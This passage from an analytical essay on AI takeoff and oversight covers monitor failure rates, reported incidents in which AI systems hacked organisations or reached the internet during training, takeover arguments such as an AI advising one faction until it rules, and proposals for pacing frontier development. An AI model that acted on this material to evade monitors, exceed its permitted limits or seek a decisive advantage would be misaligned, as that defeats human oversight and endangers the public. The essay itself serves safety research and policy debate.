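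Closing the capability gap, or even reversing it, may not be enough to make monitoring reliable. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British test in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored the older GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't explain the difference or disclose how many cases the test included, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. The monitor may have accepted plausible explanations for actions it would otherwise have reported, or models from the same family may share blind spots.

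There is also evidence that monitoring can work. OpenAI thinks that many highly destructive actions would be obvious from the actions alone, and that subtle ones, such as deliberately poor safety research, are the hardest to catch. It has also improved its monitoring by combining several kinds of monitor, including some that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the 2026 Hugging Face incident through this newer system, the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the break-in. A replay is easier than a live test because the developers already know what kind of attack to look for. But in September the system also caught a model that had reached the internet during training. It raised an alert within 15 minutes,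 and a person began investigating three minutes later.

OpenAI released Astra despite the fall in monitorability because it considers the model better behaved. In a simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. But if Astra is harder to monitor, some of that improvement may be violations the monitors missed. Astra also mentioned more often than Sol that it might be in a test, though it still had fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded those cases. Astra did worse than Sol in the AI Security Institute's simulated hacking tests, completing an attack outside its permitted limits in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for Sol.

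Losing readable reasoning could greatly weaken staged oversight even if the capability gaps between generations stay the same. As an invented example, suppose that readable reasoning provides half of an overseer's 400-point advantage and that newer models remove it. Across a 400-point gap, the best possible chance of success would fall from 58 per cent to 25 per cent. OpenAI warns that if future generations bring similar declines, it will probably soon have much less confidence that its current monitoring can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

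## When a lead is large enough to defeat a defender

If a hostile AI escapes from its developer, or a group uses its own AI to seize power, defenders can no longer just switch the AI off and have to fight it using slightly older systems. At worst, their opponent gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all opposition and take over the world. The opponent might still be too cautious to use this advantage, or might try and fail.

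Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a fast takeoff would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage, because it would finish its takeoff before rivals only a few months behind had started theirs. In a slow takeoff, several projects would probably go through the transition at the same time. Many people concluded that a slow takeoff keeps any one project from gaining this advantage, because rivals with nearly equal AI could unite against the leader.

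### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged that conclusion in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). By "soft takeoff" he meant continuous growth across many projects. He accepted Christiano's forecast that takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster, and asked how large a lead would then be decisive.

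He used military history to estimate how large a lead must be. Ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and in a dogfight between planes built thirty years apart, the newer planes would be limited only by their ammunition. Using Elo ratings for countries, he guessed that the strongest country had on several occasions been at least 400 points ahead of the entire world of thirty years earlier. A 400-point lead implies about a 91 per cent chance of winning. If a thirty-year lead was enough during the Industrial Revolution, three years should be enough when progress is ten times faster, and less than four months when it is a hundred times faster.

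At ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead equals 30 months of normal progress, far short of the 30 years in Kokotajlo's standard. By that standard, the lead would be decisive only if progress were 120 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, slightly above the top of his range.

In his simple model of how one project could stay ahead of the rest of the world, projects either publish their discoveries or hoard them. Everybody can use the published ones, so the project with the most secrets can draw on the most discoveries, even if the others together discover far more. He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, because companies would still be made up of people. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance of a single project or AI gaining a decisive advantage in such a takeoff at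 30 per cent or more.

One objection is that the other projects could pool their research. Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult because progress in AI depends on a few talented people talking face to face. This argument is weaker now that AI agents do much of the research, because companies could easily share the agents' code and notes if they wanted to.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

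Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his own argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose every project gains ten ideas a month from public research, and the leader also has 30 secret ideas. Its rivals need three months to catch up to where the leader is now. If public research becomes ten times as fast and the leader still has 30 secret ideas, its rivals need only nine days. To stay three months ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

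He compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the lead stays at three seconds. This is what happens if every project relies on its own discoveries. If a strong wind behind both cars provides 90 per cent of the leader's acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the lead in seconds shrinks greatly. Public research is like the wind because it helps the leader and its rivals equally.

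If AI progress speeds up tenfold, a three-month lead becomes worth 30 months of progress at the old pace, but only if the lead still lasts three months. It might last that long if each company's own AI did most of its research in secret, as could happen in an intelligence explosion driven by software. It would shrink if companies published their methods, hired each other's staff or learned from each other's released models.

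Kokotajlo still thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in such a takeoff, and that leads of this size were fairly common. He gave up the claim that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping one for several years. He made an exception for a company that did about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of the takeoff, which he thought would probably be enough.

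Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and easily win a war, but he didn't expect a company to do so. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government if, with AI's help, it could gain control through lobbying and activism. He usually imagined that AIs had already taken over the company.

### Small forces and large states

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo describes three conquests from the early 1500s, his best-known evidence that a modest lead can be enough to defeat a defender.

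- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, lost control of the capital, and captured it in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies.
- Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a plague and a civil war. He captured the emperor in an ambush and ruled through him, and the Spanish later ruled through puppets.
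- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque defeated states with far more resources than they had, and did so without overwhelming technology. Kokotajlo thinks they won because they had somewhat better weapons, had more experience of this kind of campaign, and were good at turning local groups against one another. He suggests that an AI could do the same by advising one group of people in a conflict with another, and end up as the real ruler of the winning side.

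The main objection is that disease was responsible for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require a period of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three history books. Plague played no part in Albuquerque's success, though he took only ports and didn't try to conquer whole empires.

Cortés's local allies made up about 99 per cent of his final army, so his victory was also a revolt by the Aztecs' enemies. This makes the conquest weaker evidence that a small force can win alone, but it supports Kokotajlo's point about recruiting allies. It also suggests that keeping people united could matter as much to defenders as having good AI.

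The three cases also don't show how often such attempts fail. Kokotajlo points out that all three conquerors came from the same small region in the same period, and that he looked for a third case only after predicting that one would exist. More importantly, the Aztecs and Incas had never seen guns or horses, whereas people fighting a new AI would already know its predecessor. An attacker's advantage also depends on its surroundings. The German army of 1939 was far stronger than any army of 1910, but in 1910 it would have struggled to get fuel and spare parts. A rogue AI would likewise need chips and electricity.

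### Why the answer differs between fields

The size of a decisive lead also depends on the kind of attack. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) argues that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment can help attackers at first and defenders later.

Software flaws show how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side has the same probability p of finding any one of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses:

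usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − p)

If p is 0.1, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. At 0.5 it has 25, and at 0.9 it has 9 again. Better tools on both sides therefore make the program less safe until each side can find half of the flaws, and safer after that.

A lead in tools greatly changes how many flaws an attacker can use. If a program has 100 flaws and each side searches independently, an attacker who finds 90 per cent of them has 27 that a defender with older tools, who finds 70 per cent, has missed. With the tools reversed, the attacker has 7. This is the case for giving defenders new models early.

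Chan and colleagues think that cyber defence could keep pace with attacks, because AI can speed up both. They are less hopeful about biology. A virus copies itself and spreads, but people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time. Suppose it takes two weeks to design a vaccine and 20 weeks to make it and vaccinate people. An AI that designs vaccines ten times as fast would cut the total from 22 weeks to just over 20. Defenders would therefore gain more from building factories and stockpiles in advance than from having the newest AI.

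Chan and colleagues also warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a country's modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyber warfare. Rivals who feared this might threaten or attack the leader while its lead was still too small to win a conflict.

### Early access to Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave defenders first access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said it would not put the model on general sale. It gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. Mythos had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

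According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026), the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos.

Some of that increase may have come from searching harder. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that Mythos was a major advance in turning known flaws into working attacks. It was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws, because the project had also increased spending sharply. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clearest improvement was therefore in building working attacks, the skill that attackers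 need most, though this also helps defenders because a working attack proves that a flaw is real.

Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. Mythos rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

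Better AI gives defenders little protection if they can't fix the flaws it finds. In the example with 100 flaws, suppose both sides find 90 per cent of them. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. If the defender fixes only 14 per cent of what it finds, as maintainers had by May, the attacker has about 79.

The May figure was an early one, and Anthropic expected many more patches. Companies could also patch their own code faster. In three weeks, they used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. But in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that so few of the reported flaws had patches, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic said that publishing them before users had updated their software would help attackers.

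### How long the head start lasted

At least one American rival was close behind from the start. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appeared in April, and it matched Mythos on some tests. Epoch AI found that those tests had used an early version of Mythos or were too easy to separate the two models. It estimated that the version Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability (with a range of 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

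In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar difference. Mythos took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme and predicted, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The first tests of Chinese models suggested a lead at least that long. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was significantly below the leading models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American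 models averaged 76.2 per cent.

The next Chinese model came much closer to Mythos Preview. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to improve the model's safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). On that test, the defenders' head start lasted slightly less than five months. After that, anyone could download a nearly equal model and weaken its safeguards.

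Other tests suggest a longer lead. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 matched the newer Mythos 5 at identifying flaws but scored 54.4 per cent to its 78.0 per cent at exploiting them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a broader index of cyber ability and places GLM-5.3 at the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, before Mythos.

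Even a fix released quickly can help attackers until users install it. Software makers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the change to find the flaw. Jaeho Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 used published fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A head start therefore helps defenders only if they find the flaw, fix it and get the update to users before the head start ends.

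In October, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access for approved security professionals. These professionals can use Anthropic's most capable released models, including future ones, with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers. This could give defenders a new head start with each generation, but only against attackers who can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

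### Shorter leads and faster progress

The wider evidence suggests that leads over China, measured in months, are shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in mid-2026. Through most of 2025, the gap between downloadable and closed models was six to ten months.

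Progress also appeared to be faster, so the capability gap may not have shrunk. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Using the midpoint of each range of lags, an eight-month lag at the earlier rate means the leading models could do tasks twice as long as the models behind them could. A lag of five and a half months at the later rate means tasks about 2.25 times as long. This comparison is rough because the two growth estimates cover overlapping periods and the lags are based on only a few models. Still, it fits Kokotajlo's correction that faster progress shortens a lead in time without necessarily reducing the lead in ability.

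A recent test shows how much one generation can matter. AISI built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, whereas GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. A company that had tested its defences only against Sol would have thought the network was secure.

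The attackers had several advantages they might not have in a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network was small, and a configuration error gave the attackers a better starting position than AISI had intended. More importantly, the network had automated protection but no security staff and no AI responding to the attack. The test therefore shows that fixed defences can fail completely against the next generation of AI, but it does not show whether people using Sol could have noticed Astra and stopped it.

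## Proposals to slow or limit the step to the next generation

If defences that hold against one generation of AI can fail completely against the next, delaying the next generation or limiting how much stronger it can be might help. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to cap the yearly growth in capability, though it named no figure. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

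Whether to slow or limit the step to the next generation became a practical question in 2026, after a series of break-ins by AI systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had hacked Hugging Face. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents in August and September.

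On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier". The AI safety writer Daniel Eth, quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it, or at least not one that nobody can turn off. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon supported Amodei, but that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

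The government's answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, but it is a voluntary one-page agreement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

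- controls inside the company, including monitoring during training;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board.

The accord appoints no common auditor and sets no standard method of testing. It calls for more checking but doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI, which fits the view that people can contain AI with ordinary safeguards. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". On 30 November, he and OpenAI's leaders separately published proposals that go further.

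### A waiting period between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Its newest element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

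Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait that starts when a model finishes training. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that safety and security staff can use the model as soon as the company approves it for internal use. This gives safety research a head start on capability research for the rest of the 14 days, which is one week if approval takes a week.

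Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The analogy is inexact, because a control rod absorbs neutrons so that each round of the reaction produces less growth, while a waiting period makes each round take longer. The wait sets a minimum generation time, which is enough, by Ord's mathematics, to rule out infinite growth by a particular date. With a 60-day wait, at most about six generations a year could each help to build the next, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait.

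The delay is smaller than the wait, because the developer can keep doing research with its older model:

delay = wait × (1 − pace with the old model ÷ pace with the new model)

A 60-day wait delays research by 30 days if the new model would double its pace, and by 10 days if the model would raise it by only 20 per cent. The rule therefore has the most effect when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, as it would in an intelligence explosion. The table shows the total delay over six generations.

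| Wait per generation | If research stops during the wait | If research continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 60 days | 12 months | 6 months |
| 90 days | 18 months | 9 months |

A waiting period doesn't limit how much better each model is than the last. It could encourage developers to take fewer, larger steps, because making the same progress in three steps instead of six halves the number of waits. Larger steps are harder for the previous generation to check. If the wait applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could also avoid it by making many small improvements. The agency would need a good measure of capability to prevent this.

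### Whether the wait is long enough

The proposal assumes people can find a new model's serious faults within the waiting period. Some checks are quick enough. Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to do much of the alignment training of a slightly stronger model, so it could repeat that work five times in 14 days. But some faults may appear only after a model has worked alone for days. If each trial takes five days and researchers need its result to design the next, they can finish two trials in 14 days, 12 in 60 days and 18 in 90 days.

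METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which is within the proposed legal wait but far longer than Anthropic's own wait. The study examined the company's pace of progress rather than the safety of one model, so it is only a rough guide to how long an outside investigation takes. If newer models keep getting harder to monitor, checks will probably take longer with each generation, and a wait that is long enough today may soon be too short.

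The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that even if people have six generations left before they can no longer stop the AI, and no progress happens during each wait, Anthropic's rule gives them only 84 more days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50. He now thinks slowing to 85 is a more accurate comparison, and that the driver should stop.

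He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. He supports a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which Scott Alexander has argued against.

Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are very large, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or why he expects to find out in time if he is wrong.

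Häggström and Amodei disagree more about what people could do with the time than about the arithmetic. Amodei's proposal assumes that something like bootstrapping can work if people have enough time at each step. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that tests on weaker AIs can't show whether a much stronger one is safe, even 18 months would mostly postpone the disaster. The time would still be valuable if people used it to agree on a complete stop.

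### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the most detail about how the company is using the time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It is also improving its training data and, before using major new methods, checking whether they would make models less safe or harder to monitor.

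Amodei says that no incident caused the delay and Anthropic will extend it if the work isn't good enough by January. Smaller research projects continue, and some of their results will probably go into the delayed model, which could then be a larger step than it would have been in November. For the same reason, the delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks.

The blog Tech Trenches points out that no outsider can verify any of this, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and the company decides when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches takes this as evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it says Anthropic later presented the same delay as safety leadership.

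The 14-day rule is even harder to check. Safety work is exempt, but an experiment can often make a model both safer and more capable. A better way to detect a model's mistakes, for example, could also supply the rewards for training a stronger one. Anthropic decides which work is exempt, and Tech Trenches notes that the company has not promised to publish a log of which jobs used the new model.

Amodei replies that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and wants the law to put independent evaluators inside the companies, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. These evaluators could judge which research counts as safety work. Zvi supports the idea but says that companies have not given evaluators everything implied by the promise of employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic shows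 how much such secrecy can keep from the public.

### Limits on capability

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposes capability limits that would stay in place until people can monitor AI well enough, whereas a waiting period ends on a fixed date even if nobody understands the new model by then. Developers would agree on a limit and on what they must achieve before exceeding it, such as finding a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Once they had met that condition, they would set a higher limit and a new condition. In effect, these limits would cap the gap between new models and the ones people know how to monitor.

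Pachocki's reason is that he expects a sudden acceleration. He thinks a leap like the one in mathematics could come as soon as 2027 in pretraining research. Simple ideas have gone unnoticed in that field for years, and AI might find many of them at once. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up. A capability limit would apply whether people or AI found the new methods, whereas a waiting period would restrict only research that uses the newest model.

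In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, support the same approach. They want limits on how far AI may exceed people, because people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improve. They also want common standards so that cautious companies don't lose out. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards. They say the pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage.

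This proposal shares Yudkowsky's view that a large enough capability gap can defeat any defence, and that steady progress can produce abrupt changes. But it assumes, more optimistically, that developers can tell when they are approaching a dangerous level, stop there together, and find a way to monitor what comes next.

Tech Trenches notes that Altman and Brockman give no number, timetable or enforcement body. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", NDTV Profit reports. The choice of number could make a great difference. If developers set the first limit at a log-perplexity of 0.70, OpenAI would reach it early in 2027 at the recent rate and would then have to stop unless a new monitoring method was ready.

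Log-perplexity is also a doubtful basis for the limit. Kaplan argues that it misses gains from reinforcement learning and that companies could easily manipulate it. OpenAI proposes using it alongside other tests. The condition for passing the limit may be even harder to define, since a monitor that catches every known kind of misbehaviour could still miss a new one. Companies waiting to train their next model would also have a strong incentive to declare that they had met the condition.

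Amodei's plan also includes capability thresholds. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as calling for a block on training or deploying models that reach them "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The main difference is that he wants a government agency to set and enforce the thresholds, while OpenAI's proposal begins with an agreement between developers.

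An older proposal would limit the rate of progress directly. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and commit not to go faster. A company could break the commitment if keeping it would mean falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This exception makes the commitment easier to accept but could also make it worthless, because most companies can find a competitor they consider less cautious.

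### Reporting generation times

Ord suggests that AI laboratories report their generation times, and Chan and colleagues propose reporting on automated AI research. These reports would help people notice an acceleration in time to respond, but would not themselves slow development.

A useful report would give the date each model finished training, the date it began to help with research, and the date pretraining began on the first model it helped design. Release dates are a poor substitute because companies hold models back, and training end dates aren't enough on their own because training runs can overlap.

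If each generation adds the same amount of capability but the generation time falls from six months to four and then to two, progress becomes three times as fast. The size of the steps doesn't show this, but reports of generation times would, even if the company released none of the models. An inspector could also use these records to check whether the company had observed a waiting period, which requires knowing when training ended and when the model first worked on its successor.

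People can support reporting without agreeing about takeoff. Those who expect an explosion would look for generation times that keep shrinking, while those who expect bottlenecks would look for them to level off. The main drawback is that detailed reports could help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Companies could give the full figures to a regulator and publish only a summary.

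### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thinks the leading companies are using safety to gain control of their own regulation. This is called regulatory capture, and it usually produces rules that protect established companies from competition. When Amodei first called for pacing, Sacks answered "go ahead". In his post, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and can slow down without anyone's permission. He thought liability for damage and customers' demand for reliable products already gave them good reasons to do so. He called coordination between them a cartel and said METR was not independent because it was "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff.

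Sacks had previously compared a system for testing models before release to an American motor vehicle office, where new models would wait for approval. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture.

A column on the conservative site Townhall, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), gives the economic argument. Audits are largely a fixed cost, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up. For example, a $10 million audit costs 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns $50 million.

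Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most start-ups. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a small company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs as Anthropic with much less money. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they followed the new rules. That answers Sacks's complaint that regulation would replace product liability. But liability works mainly by making companies pay after the damage, so it would be of little use against an AI that had taken control.

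Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily is fair when applied to Anthropic's own decisions, and Häggström would agree with it. But it works less well if other companies are close behind, and Google's Gemini 4 releases weaken the argument that only two companies matter. Amodei also says some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

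Tech Trenches gives a different reason for suspicion. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting a much weaker draft bill in Congress. Under that bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei's November essay says states should be free to go further in most areas. Critics can reasonably ask whether Anthropic will support the essay's position or the weaker bill's when Congress writes a law.

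The AI researcher Jeremy Howard worries more about the concentration of power. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he suggests that a company that wants to slow self-improvement should stop using the top-ranked model for its own frontier research but let everyone else use it. He doesn't want a slowdown, but argues that this rule would keep the frontier from advancing. However, a rival could use the model to build a better one, so the frontier could still advance. The rule would narrow the gap between companies, whereas a waiting period lets the leader use its best model once the wait is over.

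### The lead over China

Freedom Bunker objects that Amodei's proposed law would bind only American companies. If research stopped during each wait, the waits for six generations would use up the American lead, which he estimates at six to twelve months. Even if research continued at half speed, four 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace.

Chinese companies might not keep up their pace if the frontier slowed, because they can learn from American models and methods and would have less to copy. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests when measured by whether China could advance the frontier alone. But the best Chinese model nearly matched Mythos Preview on one hacking test within five months, so the lead may be much smaller in some dangerous skills than in others.

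Amodei thinks the United States has room to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, mainly by restricting its access to advanced chips. He also wants a safety agreement with China, and welcomes the two governments' agreement to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The first Chinese reactions to the September proposal were hostile. The state newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance of the technology.

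The chip restrictions may make an agreement harder to reach, since China has less reason to accept common limits from a country that is trying to hold it back. Without an agreement, the case for waiting depends partly on whether losing control of a new model is a greater danger than losing the lead to China. A lead offers little protection if a country's own newest model might escape its control, so using some of that lead for safety checks makes sense. If people can control each model fairly easily, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, the same delay adds much less safety and gives up more of the advantage over a rival.

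## How far takeoff assumptions explain disagreement about catastrophe

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and people's estimates of that differ enormously. Disagreement about takeoff speed is a common explanation and accounts for some of the difference, since people who expect AI to go far beyond human ability within months tend to be more frightened than those who expect it to take decades. But much of the disagreement would probably remain if everybody agreed about speed.

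### Splitting an estimate

Anyone who estimates the chance of catastrophe is combining a belief about how takeoff will go with beliefs about how dangerous each kind of takeoff would be. If there are only two kinds, fast and slow, the calculation is:

chance of catastrophe = (chance of fast × risk if fast) + (chance of slow × risk if slow)

The table applies it to three imaginary people.

| | Chance of fast takeoff | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Chance of catastrophe |
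|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| Ben | 10% | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| Carol | 10% | 80% | 40% | 44% |

Anna's and Ben's estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by 24 percentage points, entirely because they disagree about takeoff speed. Ben's and Carol's differ by 30 points because they disagree about how well people would cope, although they agree about takeoff. Anna's and Carol's estimates are close, but for quite different reasons. Agreeing about takeoff can increase a disagreement about catastrophe. If Anna persuaded Carol that a fast takeoff was 70 per cent likely, Carol's estimate would rise to 68 per cent, and the difference between them would grow from 6 points to 30.

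A change of mind about speed matters only to the extent that someone thinks a fast takeoff is more dangerous than a slow one:

change in estimate = change in chance of fast × (risk if fast − risk if slow)

This affects the three positions on human-aided defence very differently. In the next table, each position has an invented pair of risks, and the chance of a fast takeoff rises from 10 to 70 per cent.

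| Position | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Rise in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will outrun any defence | 95% | 85% | 6 points |
| Each generation can help control the next | 60% | 10% | 30 points |
| People with weaker AI can match a stronger AI | 3% | 1% | 1.2 points |

Takeoff speed matters most to supporters of bootstrapping, because their plan needs time at each step. Yudkowsky thinks it makes no difference whether an AI becomes dangerous in a day or a decade, so evidence of a slower takeoff should reassure him very little. People who trust ordinary safeguards and physical delays shouldn't be much more alarmed by evidence of a faster takeoff, unless it also makes them doubt the safeguards.

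A real forecast needs more than two kinds of takeoff. Sarma and colleagues add a third possibility, in which shortages of hardware, data or new ideas delay superintelligence until a decade or more after AI can do all AI research. The same calculation works for any number of kinds if everyone defines them the same way, but people mean different things by "slow".

### What podcast guests argue about

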